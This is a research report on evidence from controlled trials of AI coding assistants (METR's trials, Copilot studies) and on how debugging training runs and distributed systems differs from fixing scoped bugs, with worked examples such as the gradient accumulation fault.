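| Peng and colleagues | Toy web server in JavaScript | 71 minutes with AI, 161 without | 95 freelancers | Twelve visible tests pass | Copilot, mid-2022 | Time ratio 0.44 | No | No | No |
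| Paradis and colleagues | Logging service in C++ | 96 minutes with AI, 114 without | 96 Google engineers | All tests pass | Google's own features, mid-2024 | Time ratio 0.79 (0.60 to 1.03) | No | No | Very little |
| Borg and colleagues, first stage (AI use not random) | New feature in a Java web application | A few hours | 39 solutions with AI, 37 without | Acceptance tests pass | Completion and chat tools, late 2024 | Median time 31% shorter | No | No | Some, on when to stop improving |
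| Borg and colleagues, second stage | Extending a first-stage solution without AI | Median 136 or 173 minutes | 75 developers | Acceptance tests pass | None | No detectable difference | No | No | Some, on when to stop improving |
| Shen and Tamkin, at Anthropic | Two features with an unfamiliar Python library | Up to 35 minutes | 52 mostly junior engineers | Both features finished | Chat assistant, published 2026 | 23 minutes against 25, not significant | No | No | No |
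| Cui and colleagues | Normal job | Two to eight months | 4,867 developers at three firms | Pull requests counted | Copilot, 2024 or earlier | 26% more pull requests | Depends on job | Depends on job | Depends on job |
| Butler and colleagues | Normal job | Three weeks | 35 with Copilot, 29 without | Pull requests and activity logs | Copilot, between 2022 and 2024 | No significant difference | Depends on job | Depends on job | Depends on job |
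| Bennett and colleagues | 14 features in a company application | Two blocks of 3.5 hours | 6,806 assigned | Hidden tests, scored by points | Copilot with Claude models, August 2026 | None listed yet | No | No | Some, in reading the interviews |

The company trials probably contained little ML work. In Butler and colleagues' final sample, 53% of engineers mainly used C#, 17% used C++ and 17% used JavaScript or TypeScript. The remaining 13% used several other languages, including Python, the usual language of machine learning. Cui and colleagues' sample was large enough that it may have included some ML engineers, but the pooled figure of 26% doesn't show whether the tool helped those engineers more or less than everyone else.

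Nobody has built a set exercise around a training run, and the practical difficulties probably explain why. The experimenters would have to supply processors for every participant, who might spend most of the session waiting for training to finish. Training also involves some randomness, so the same correct code can score slightly differently each time. Success would therefore have to mean a score that is probably high enough, instead of passing every test. Such an exercise is possible, but it would cost more per participant, and the noisier outcome would require more participants.

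### How little the studies measure in common

Trials that report task time have measured it in different ways. Peng and colleagues counted the full time from handing over the code to the first fully passing submission, including breaks. Paradis and colleagues counted time in the code editor and related tools. Borg and colleagues planned to use timestamps, but 73 of their 151 participants didn't finish in one sitting, so they mostly replaced those participants' recorded times with estimates the participants emailed. METR's first trial used developers' own reports of their working time.

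These methods would give similar answers for a half-hour exercise. If an engineer leaves a training run going overnight, the first method would count the whole night and the second almost none of it, which can greatly change the time ratio, as in the earlier ten-hour example.

Measures vary even more across the wider literature. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants, including surveys and interviews as well as experiments. They found 187 different markers, their term for any way a study measures productivity or something related to it. A typical paper used about five. Time was the most common category, but half of the time markers recorded how long people felt a task took or how much time they thought they had saved. Wittig and colleagues concluded that results on time can usually be compared only by direction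 (faster or slower), not by size.

Results also depended on how researchers measured productivity. Those based on people's perceptions were positive in 71% of cases, compared with 55% for objective measures such as timings and counts of code changes. Developers in METR's first trial also had a more positive view than the objective measurements supported, believing AI had sped them up.

The review gives little basis for estimating how the effect of AI varies with the type of task. Of the 27 papers that studied productivity explicitly, only 15 discussed any factor that might have influenced their results, such as the developer's experience or the difficulty of the task. Together they named 44 factors, 21 of which came from METR's first trial. Only four papers discussed task or project complexity. In those four, AI tended to help less as the work became more complex, though Wittig and colleagues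 treat this only as a tendency because so few studies looked. If ML research engineering is complex in the same sense, AI may help less there too.

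## How much machine learning work was in METR's trials of open-source developers?

At least 40 of the 246 issues (16%) in METR's first trial came from machine learning libraries. Only 12 of these came from libraries for large language models, and most of the 40 were probably routine library maintenance without experiments. This count is based on the projects METR named, which were most of them. METR's second trial covered ten times as many projects, but its published account doesn't include the number that involve ML.

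### The 2025 trial

METR hoped to recruit people who work on AI. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR advertised on Reddit's machine learning forum and searched GitHub for contributors to popular projects, including projects tagged "llm" or "deep-learning". The call for participants listed relevance to AI research as a bonus. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, METR narrowed them to about 20, and the final results came from 16.

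From February to June 2025, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished most of the issues in February and March. Nearly all had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor, so METR gave everyone a short live training session. METR randomly assigned 136 issues to the AI condition and 110 to the no-AI condition. Issues took two hours on average.

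Developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but issues in the AI condition took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After the trial, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked 54 machine learning experts, some from frontier laboratories, to predict the result. On average they expected a 38% time saving, and none predicted a slowdown.

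METR's regression, which adjusts for forecast difficulty, works on the logarithm of task time:

log(T) = α + β × AI + δ × log(F) + ε

Here T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The time ratio is e raised to the power β, so a β of about 0.17 gives 1.19. Because the equation uses logarithms, it treats the effect of AI as the same proportion of the time for a 20-minute fix as for a four-hour feature. This makes it easy to apply the figure to longer ML tasks, but the trial had few long tasks on which to check it.

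The slowdown doesn't seem to come from how METR calculated it. Four other estimators gave similar results. On issues with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own time reports. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

### Counting the machine learning issues

Four of the 16 developers worked on ML libraries, one developer per library.

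| Project | What it is | Developers | Issues with AI allowed | Issues without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | Library of models for analysing text | 1 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| scikit-learn | General-purpose machine learning library | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-NeoX | Code for training large language models on many processors | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Transformers | Library for running and training published models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
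| **All four** | | **4** | **22** | **18** | **40** |
| Other named projects | Compilers, testing tools, web software and others | 8 | 81 | 70 | 151 |
| Unnamed projects | Not published | 4 | 33 | 22 | 55 |

These are minimum counts, because METR withheld a project's name unless its developer agreed to publish it. If all 55 issues from unnamed projects were ML work, the share would rise from 16% to 39%, though that seems unlikely given how few of the named projects are ML libraries. The count of 40 also leaves out 39 issues from two named projects that are close to ML. Mito is a spreadsheet tool for analysing data in Python, and Trieve is a search service for AI applications. A product engineer at an AI company might do similar work, but neither project exists to train models.

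Projects for training large models come closest to the work of a frontier laboratory, and GPT-NeoX is the trial's only real example. It accounts for ten issues, 4% of those in the trial.

Becker and colleagues don't report a separate result for the ML libraries, and it would be too imprecise to be much use. If the ML issues varied as much as the others, the standard error of β would be about two and a half times as large, because there would be only 22 and 18 issues in the two conditions instead of 136 and 110. If the ML issues also showed a ratio of 1.19, the confidence interval would run from about 0.81 to 1.75. For the 12 issues in the two large-model libraries, it would run from about 0.6 to 2.4, or from a large time saving to more than double the time.

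Each library also had only one developer, so if the flair issues went unusually badly with AI, the cause might be the text-analysis code or how that developer used Cursor.

The contributor to GPT-NeoX, the most relevant project, also had much less practice with its code than most other participants had with theirs. The published figure for this developer is about 30 commits, while the average participant had made 1,500. METR rounded these figures heavily to protect anonymity, so the real number could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 100, but even 100 would be far below the average.

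### What an issue in a machine learning library involves

The issues were typically bug reports, feature requests and other items from a project's to-do list. CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, which describes the trial's public dataset for students, characterises them similarly. METR asked developers to label each issue as a bug fix, new feature, exploration or refactor. "Exploration" sounds most like research, but Becker and colleagues give no results by label.

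Most work on a library is maintenance, even when the library is for ML. A scikit-learn developer might add a clear error message for users who supply data with missing values. She changes a function, adds a test and is finished when the reviewer accepts the change. She doesn't need to train a model to find out how well it performs. A research engineer may use the same library all day, but she uses it to find out whether some change makes a model better.

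GPT-NeoX issues could be closer to research engineering, because a new feature might need a trial run on several processors to check that they exchange data correctly. But METR timed the work only up to an acceptable pull request, and a research engineer would usually go on to use the feature in an experiment.

METR (2025) later published some of the trial's issues in detail when it tested how well an AI agent could do them alone. Of the 18 issues it chose, 15 came from stdlib, a JavaScript library for numerical computing, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. None came from an ML library. One issue asked for a function that returns part of a string without cutting an emoji in half. It gave the function's name and three inputs, and linked to a related function already in the library. METR describes these instructions as specific and unambiguous. The maintainer's finished version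 came with 26 test cases.

The 18 issues are about as clear as scoped tickets get. METR considers them similar to the others in the trial, but it picked only issues for which the maintainer had written tests, and it acknowledges that these may be clearer than average.

The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to merge. Those that passed the tests would still have needed about 26 minutes of human work on average before merging, compared with the 1.3 hours maintainers took to do an issue themselves. All of the passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. These estimates are rough because the reviewers weren't the original maintainers, but they show that much of the job was meeting the project's standards.

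METR says agents may do better on projects with looser requirements. If so, the trial understates how much early-2025 tools would have helped with throwaway research code, at least where an engineer could tell whether the code was correct.

The limits on tasks also excluded research. Developers had to keep issues short and list at least ten improvements that were "relatively independent" of each other. The second requirement suits a library with a backlog of bugs. An ML research engineer could list ten repairs to her team's data loader, but she couldn't sensibly list her next ten experiments, because each result determines what she tries next.

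Developers also deliberately abandoned 24 issues, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. Becker and colleagues checked these and found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason, so the comparison between the two conditions is probably sound. But finding out that something is too hard or doesn't work is a normal outcome of research, and a trial that times only completed issues leaves it out.

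METR counted only active working time. It told developers to report two and a half hours for an issue that took two and a half hours of work spread over a week, and not to count time spent waiting for a review. The trial excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code. METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. The starting list of labels included waiting on a compiler and running tests but not watching a training run, presumably because METR didn't expect much of that.

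### Which causes of the slowdown would hold in a laboratory?

Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations for the 19% slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their code very well, worked in large and complex projects, got unreliable output from the tools, and relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. The evidence comes from interviews, recordings and comparisons between small groups of issues, and they call it speculative. It's still the best available guide to whether the slowdown would carry over to an AI laboratory.

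Familiarity would carry over to only some of the work. One participant said of specialised code that he maintained himself, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves a change) for the first time, guessed that AI had saved three hours. An engineer who has looked after a laboratory's training system for years is like the first participant. Someone testing a new idea in another team's code is more like the second, and such work may be common, since many of the staff Anthropic surveyed said they used Claude daily to understand existing code.

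The effect of project size is harder to apply to ML research engineering, partly because laboratories don't publish their code. Participants complained that AI edited the wrong parts of large files or introduced as many errors as it fixed. Most of the ML libraries were smaller than the trial's average of over a million lines. GPT-NeoX had about 100,000 and flair about 60,000, though Transformers had two million. A laboratory's training system is probably large, but an experiment may only need a short script that calls it. The system's size would then matter less than whether the script uses it correctly.

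Unwritten knowledge probably matters at least as much in a laboratory as in these open-source projects. One participant said the model couldn't tell that a strange-looking line was there for compatibility with older versions because, unlike him, it didn't know what data the code would have to handle. METR was confident that its agent had enough context for the 18 issues because these projects discuss everything in public. In a laboratory, that context is more likely to be in private messages or somebody's memory. An engineer might know that one dataset has a corrupted section, or that a colleague tried the same idea and gave up.

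Laboratories can reduce this problem by connecting their tools to internal documents and chat, though this wouldn't help with hunches that nobody wrote down.

The tools' unreliability is the factor most likely to be out of date. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. When they were allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve an issue, then deleted everything and wrote the code himself. Any of these figures could be very different with the agents of late 2026.

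Practice with the tools may also matter, although there is little evidence for this. Becker and colleagues found no improvement over developers' first 50 hours with Cursor, but the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. Most engineers at AI companies have had far more practice than that.

Over-optimism is the factor with the most direct evidence from ML staff, since the ML experts misjudged the trial by even more than the participants did. This is a reason to doubt lab employees' estimates of how much faster AI makes them. They may be better at judging which tasks AI helps with most. In the trial, the slowdown shrank steadily as a developer's forecast saving grew, and it disappeared on issues where the developer expected AI to cut the time by at least a third. An ML engineer who says that AI helps more with plotting scripts than with debugging is probably worth believing,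 even if she overestimates how much it helps with both.

Participants' comments in the paper rarely concern ML. One participant working with unfamiliar datasets found AI useful for general questions about them. Quentin Anthony, a GPT-NeoX developer, was one of the 16 participants, and IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports his view that the human element is also important. That comment is too general to show how well AI worked on distributed training code.

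### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, 10 from the original trial and 47 new, who worked on 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. METR assigned tasks to the two conditions as before but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

With AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

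If anything, the newcomers gained less from AI than the returning developers. This is slightly surprising, because METR recruited the newcomers from a wider range of projects, including smaller, less mature and more greenfield ones, where the first trial suggested AI should help more. The two groups' intervals overlap so much that the gap may be chance, and the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who didn't. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that AI would greatly speed up work in small, new research codebases.

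METR treats both estimates as unreliable, mainly because of selection effects. Participants held back some tasks, and the trial also lost developers because more of them than before refused to do half their work without AI. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably made the selection effects worse.

A few missing tasks can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour. If she submits all ten, they take 74 hours with AI instead of 100, a ratio of 0.74. If she holds back the two one-hour tasks, the other eight take 72 hours instead of 80, a ratio of 0.90. The first trial suggests that developers are fairly good at telling which tasks AI will help with most, so the tasks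 they held back were probably the ones with the largest time savings.

TFD, who writes the blog The Floating Droid, used the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) to estimate how large this bias might be. TFD found a speedup of 6% across all tasks. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

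TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most. For the missing tasks, TFD added the seven-point gap between 12% and 5% to the overall 6% to get 13%, then averaged 6% and 13% to get about 9.5%. The same calculation for the developer with the largest gain starts at 25% and adds seven points to get 32%, for an average of about 28.5%. Averaging 9.5% and 28.5% gives 19%, close to the 20% that TFD reports.

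TFD chose values that lean towards a large speedup and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The method also can't account for missing tasks that are unlike any in the data, which would be a problem if some of them would have taken ten times as long without AI. Still, fairly strong assumptions about selection move the estimate from 6% to about 20% (a ratio of 0.80), which is much less than many developers claim for themselves.

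Some of the withheld tasks may also exaggerate the benefit of AI, since a developer without it might never have started the 20-hour task. Epoch AI makes this point about its estimate of how long engineers would have needed to build Codex by hand. Without AI they would have built less, or something different, so the hours apparently saved are an upper limit on the real gain. Participants in the follow-up also told METR that they attempted different kinds of task once they had agents. Even a correct time ratio for a fixed list of tasks can therefore overstate how much more useful work gets done.

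METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but calls the trial method "now unreliable". The claim of a speedup depends more on METR's conversations with participants and its reasoning about who stayed away than on the two estimates. METR describes the data as only very weak evidence for how much the effect has grown. It is changing the design and trying other approaches, including the survey of technical workers it ran in early 2026.

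The selection problem could easily be worse for ML research engineers. If AI is already used in most of a laboratory's research work, as Anthropic estimates for its own, few engineers there would agree to do half of their tasks without it. Those who did agree might be the ones whose work AI helps least.

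## How does debugging a training run or a distributed system differ from fixing a scoped bug?

The biggest difference is in finding out what is wrong. Someone has usually described a scoped bug before a developer starts work on it, and a test can confirm the repair within minutes. An engineer with a faulty training run may not notice the problem for days, and may then need several more runs to find the cause. In both cases the repair can be a few lines of code.

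### Fixing a scoped bug

Suppose a user of a calendar library reports that yearly events created on 29 February disappear the following year. The developer reproduces the bug by following the steps in the report. She finds the line that produces 29 February even in non-leap years and changes it to use 28 February in those years. Then she writes a test that creates such an event and checks that it still appears a year later. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so she submits the change.

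The developer knows whether the event should be there. She can rerun the test as often as she likes because it takes seconds and gives the same result each time. An AI agent can use the same test to check its own work, so it can try repeated fixes without asking her.

Some ordinary bugs are also hard to find. A fault that appears only when two operations happen at the same instant can take a good developer a week to find. Developer trials tend to leave such bugs out. METR's first trial, for example, asked for issues that would take two hours or less where possible.

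### A training fault that raised no error

Many training bugs crash the program with an error message, but others fail silently and show up only as a worse or misleading result. One silent failure that became widely known in October 2024 is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and engineers normally average it over all the tokens in a batch of text. After each batch, the training code calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Large batches often don't fit in a GPU's memory, so the code can split a batch into smaller ones, add up their gradients and adjust the parameters once at the end. This is called gradient accumulation, and the result should match that of the full batch.

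Suppose a batch of 100 tokens is split into one of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4 and one of 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. The total loss is 10 × 4 + 90 × 2 = 220, so the mean over all 100 tokens is 2.2. The faulty code averaged the two means instead, giving (4 + 2)/2 = 3.0. The shorter batch then gets half the weight in the update although it holds a tenth of the tokens, so each of its tokens counts nine times as much as a token in the longer batch.

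Nothing crashes, and 3.0 is a plausible loss. The model still learns, but with its data weighted incorrectly. The error can go in either direction. If the short batch had a mean loss of 2 and the long one had 4, the correct figure would be 3.8, but the faulty code would still report 3.0, making the loss look better than it is. If both small batches hold the same number of tokens, the two calculations agree, so a quick check on examples of equal length would miss the bug.

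*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes how developers at Unsloth, which makes software for training language models, tracked down the cause. One researcher had noticed the discrepancy in 2021, and another rediscovered it in October 2024. To try to reproduce it, the Unsloth developers trained a model on 16 examples per update but split those 16 in five different ways, from a single batch of 16 to 16 batches of one. All five runs should have had the same loss, but the loss was higher when they split the examples into more batches.

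One popular explanation was rounding error, since computers store numbers with limited precision and accumulation adds up many of them. But researchers had seen the same discrepancy with a more precise number format. As a test, Unsloth's developers removed the division by the number of tokens, and all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause. They fixed it by first counting the tokens in all the small batches, then dividing the total loss once. They also found a rounding error, but it was tiny.

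Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains how the same fault affected the Transformers library. Each model's default loss function averaged over the tokens it received. Separate training code called that function once for each small batch and combined the results. A test of either part alone would probably have passed. The repair changed a few lines, and Hugging Face shipped a first version in under 24 hours.

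The fault remained in widely used software for about three years after someone first noticed it. Unsloth's developers worked on it for about a week, and the best-known library had a fix within a day. A developer trial could have included the fix, since an issue asking someone to divide the loss by the total number of tokens would be an ordinary scoped ticket, and METR's first trial did include two issues from Transformers. AI would probably speed up the fix, but that was already the quickest part of the job.

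Fixing the libraries doesn't stop the fault from coming back in new code. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* still tells users who write their own loss function to include the token count, so that the trainer divides by tokens rather than by a fixed number of steps. In the undated PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user asked others to check the code for anything odd, then worked out the cause from two sequences of 7 and 10 tokens. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) says Unsloth's report showed that most training frameworks had critical problems of this kind.

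### Why diagnosis takes so long

An engineer can rarely look up what the result should have been. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that, in the libraries training code depends on, programs can detect crashes automatically, but silent bugs have no universal criterion of correctness, so developers have to design each check for a particular function and its inputs. Gradient accumulation was a fortunate case because, in theory, two procedures had to give the same result. No theory predicts how well a model with sparse attention should score, so when one scores poorly, an engineer may be unable to tell whether the cause is a bug or a bad idea.

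Results are also noisy because both training and scoring a model involve randomness. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, the Kimi K3 agent trained a second model on nearly twice as many examples as the first, and the number of validation tasks solved rose from 60 to 63 out of 150. The second model solved 20 tasks that the first failed, and failed 17 that the first solved. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a gap of three or more among these 37 changes would appear about three-quarters of the time.

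Repeating runs helps, but it takes a lot of computing time. If a bug lowers a model's test score by one point, and scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of about one point, an engineer who compares one faulty run with one correct run will see the faulty version score higher about 24% of the time. With four runs of each version, this falls to about 8%. If each run takes ten hours, testing this one possible cause takes 80 hours of computing instead of 20.

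A bug in a training run can have many possible causes, and most are outside the model itself. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that checks a model for common mistakes before training, and estimates how many real bugs it could catch. One published collection held 28 reproduced cases from PyTorch, the most common library for building models. Of these, 13 raised an error, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent, meaning they raised no error. A check of the model could have caught only three of the nine. It could also have caught three of the 18 silent training errors in a second collection. The other 15 included data lost in transfers between GPUs, faults in distributed-training libraries, and a training loop that never cleared its old gradients.

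Both collections are small, and neither can show how often engineers meet each kind of bug. They do suggest that testing the model alone would miss most silent failures, and they show that a good share of training bugs produce an error message. Once the message appears, fixing one of these bugs may be much like fixing a scoped bug, but that may not happen until ten hours into a run.

Silent failures can take just as long to show. *TTrace* (2025) describes a distributed training bug that took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to make the loss curve differ by 3% from a correct program's. An engineer who checked after one hour would have had little reason to worry. A smaller model would give answers sooner, but some faults occur only at full size or on many machines.

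*TTrace* proposes running a trusted reference program and the suspect program with the same starting parameters and data, then comparing the results. The reference results provide the correct answer that was missing. But someone has to write the reference program and trust it, and small rounding errors can be hard to tell from the effects of a bug. For a new research idea, a reference program may not exist.

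### Faults across many processors

In the simplest form of distributed training, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each step, the GPUs combine their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. They do this through a collective operation, which finishes only when every GPU has joined. If one GPU stalls, the others wait for it and the run hangs, often with no message about the cause.

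When a faulty GPU holds up a training job, the GPU that seems most stuck is usually a healthy one waiting for it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies which operations are holding up the whole job. The faulty GPU is usually the one that spent much less time in communication than the others, because it arrived last and didn't have to wait. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs. The paper reports tests of the tool on about 1,500 deliberately caused failures across dozens of training jobs.

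A run can also hang when all the hardware works. Suppose a model learns from text and images, and the batch on GPU 7 contains no images. GPU 7 skips the operation that combines image gradients and moves on to the next one, while every other GPU waits at the skipped operation. If the two operations carry data of the same size, the GPUs may instead combine unrelated numbers and continue. This bug depends on the data, so it might first appear after thousands of normal steps. The developer of the calendar library could reproduce her bug in a minute, but to reproduce this one, an engineer would need to know which batch caused it.

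Hardware faults are rare on any one machine but common in a large run. If each GPU failed once every five years on average, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 4.4 hours, and one on 100,000 GPUs about every 26 minutes. Training code therefore saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. With hourly checkpoints, each failure wastes an average of half an hour of computing on every GPU, plus the time to restart.

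*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how the company handles these faults. If a fault clearly comes from one machine, such as a missing GPU or a failed disk, the system stops the job and removes that machine. If training crashes or the loss stops being a valid number, and the cause is unclear, the system suspends training and runs diagnostic tests. It can also retry the job, go back to an earlier version of the user's code, or replay work to catch a processor that returns wrong numbers without reporting an error.

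ByteDance's engineers often prefer to isolate a fault quickly and roughly instead of finding its exact cause, because GPU time is the most expensive resource in a training cluster. This is sensible, but it makes the work hard to put into a developer trial. A library maintainer needs to understand a bug well enough to satisfy a reviewer, while an engineer on call for a training run may be finished once the run is moving again, even if nobody learns what went wrong.

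Much of this diagnosis is already automated. *Mycroft* (2025) reports that developers and operators struggle to trace faults through the libraries GPUs use to communicate, which wastes hardware and labour. Its tool follows the dependencies between operations and found the GPU responsible within 20 seconds in 60% of cases. This method doesn't need a language model. An engineer in the no-AI condition of a trial might still have such a tool, so a language model could speed up only the remaining diagnosis.

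### How waiting affects the measured time

In *VibeTraining-Bench*, waiting and grading took 35% to 95% of the AI agents' elapsed time across all runs with usable records. The 35% figure came from a GPT-6 Astra run whose records don't account for 36% of its time, so the true share could be higher. These figures cover only AI agents, so they don't measure human working time.

Computing logs have the same limitation. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed the development of Moshi, a speech model from the research laboratory Kyutai. Debugging and failed runs used almost 14% of the computing. Of the 3,534 training runs in the logs, 1,472 (about 42%) failed. Failed runs alone used about a tenth of the computing, an average of about a day each on an eight-GPU machine. Most were probably much shorter, since a few large runs raise the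 average.

López-Rauhut and colleagues count a run as failed if its result was too poor to use. Some of these runs had bugs, but others had badly chosen settings or tested designs that didn't work, so the 14% figure doesn't measure how much computing bugs wasted. It is an even weaker measure of people's time, because a run that crashes in its first minute might take an afternoon to understand, while a week-long failure might need no investigation. Runs that used less than one GPU-day made up 42% of all runs but almost none of the computing, and many of them were for debugging, so the share of computing probably understates how much of the staff's time debugging took.

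The delay also affects which kind of AI help is most valuable. Suppose an engineer needs five rounds to find a fault, and in each round she spends 30 minutes studying the results and choosing the next test, then waits three hours for a run. The table compares two hypothetical AI tools, one that halves her work in each round and one that reduces the number of rounds to three by suggesting better tests.

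| | Rounds | Working hours | Elapsed hours | Time ratio, working | Time ratio, elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | | |
| AI halves the work in each round | 5 | 1.25 | 16.25 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| AI cuts the number of rounds | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The tool that halves the work is better when measured by working time, as in METR's first trial. But it hardly reduces elapsed time, while the tool that suggests better tests saves seven hours. For the calendar bug, working time and elapsed time are almost the same because its test takes seconds.

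Engineers can do other work while they wait, so elapsed time isn't all lost. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and were running more experiments. Working time is the better measure of a fault's effect on engineers if they can fill the wait with useful work, but elapsed time matters more if a project can't continue until someone finds the fault.

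### Can AI find the fault?

AI might help less with training faults than with scoped bugs. The evidence may be spread across logs from thousands of machines, settings files, recent code changes and an engineer's memory of a similar problem. Each fault may also be new, so a model has few examples to learn from. If the model suggests the wrong cause, the engineer may need a three-hour run to rule it out. But reading logs is tedious, and people do it badly late at night, while an AI system can watch a run all night and compare hundreds of machines.

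The best evidence on research bugs comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. These were considerably harder than the issues in METR's first trial. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of the 41, and outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that many debugging tasks involve searching through large amounts of information, so scattered evidence may be less of an obstacle for AI than it seems, if the system can access it.

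This is impressive, but it doesn't measure time saved. The test includes only bugs that people eventually solved, and for most of them the model presumably knew there was a bug to find. For three years, most people who used the faulty gradient accumulation didn't know it had one. An engineer also has to check each diagnosis, since she can't tell in advance which are wrong. OpenAI says that research debugging is not fully solved and that the score was below its indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement.

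*VibeTraining-Bench* describes two cases in which agents diagnosed training problems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol meant to continue training an existing model but gave the loading code the wrong folder, and the code started from random parameters without raising an error. The agent made this mistake in three attempts, and the model from the last one solved none of 50 validation tasks. After the agent corrected the path, with the same data and settings, the model solved 12. In another run, GPT-6 Astra read the records of failed attempts and noticed that its model was using the wrong installation of Python. Fixing this raised the number of tasks solved from 45 to 55 out of 150, with no further training.

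A score of zero is an unusually clear symptom, though, especially after an earlier model had solved seven tasks. If the wrong path had pointed to a slightly older version of the model, the score might have been 10 instead of 12, and the agent might easily have attributed the difference to chance.

The reported gains are bigger for faults in large clusters. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. Its developers are trying out AI agents that investigate the problems the system detects, and they report that the average diagnosis time fell from tens of minutes to a few minutes. If 30 minutes became five, the time ratio would be 0.17, lower than in any of the developer trials. But these are the developers' preliminary results with their own system, they cover only diagnosis, and engineers still have to confirm the root cause.

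*SIGMA* (2025) describes another group of AI agents for cluster faults, and explains why AI may be well suited to them. Because GPUs in a training run work in step, healthy machines should produce very similar readings, and a machine that differs from the rest is suspect. The other machines show what the readings should be, whereas an engineer debugging a new model has no such reference. Comparing machines wouldn't reveal a fault like the one in gradient accumulation, because it would affect every machine in the same way.

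Diagnostic tools may also do worse on new research code than their test scores suggest. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) tested automated methods that learn to recognise faults from measurements taken during training. Some measurements helped detect a mismatch between training and validation results in familiar programs but were much less useful on unfamiliar ones. Signs of numerical instability remained more useful. These methods aren't AI agents that can read code, so the result applies only loosely to agents. It is still relevant because research engineers work on unfamiliar programs more often than most developers do.

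A laboratory could test AI diagnosis by randomly deciding, for each hardware fault, whether engineers may use AI. This would avoid the problem of withheld tasks in METR's second trial, because engineers don't choose which faults occur and the laboratory could enter every one. The main obstacle would be the cost of the no-AI condition, because thousands of GPUs might sit idle while an engineer searched the logs by hand.

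## Are experiment code and exploratory analysis closer to the tasks that trials have used?

Writing experiment code is often closer to trial tasks than debugging a training run is, because much of the code is short, new and easy to describe. Exploratory analysis uses similar code, but an engineer can rarely say in advance what a finished analysis would look like. In both kinds of work, AI tools can quickly produce something that runs and looks complete. A trial that measured only how long the task took would record a large time saving even if the result was wrong.

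### Setting up an experiment

Suppose an engineer wants to compare two learning-rate schedules, which control the size of a model's parameter updates over the course of training. She plans to try both at three model sizes and train each combination from three random starting points, so she needs 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 runs.

She starts with a configuration sweep, a list of the settings for all 18 runs. A launch script reads the list, requests GPUs from the cluster and submits the jobs. An evaluation harness then loads each trained model and scores it on the same test questions, and a last script collects the scores into a results table.

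Each piece of experiment code or exploratory analysis might take an hour or two to write. It is written from scratch, like the HTTP-server exercise that freelancers finished in less than half the time with Copilot. METR says the slowdown in its 2025 trial is compatible with large speedups on small new projects.

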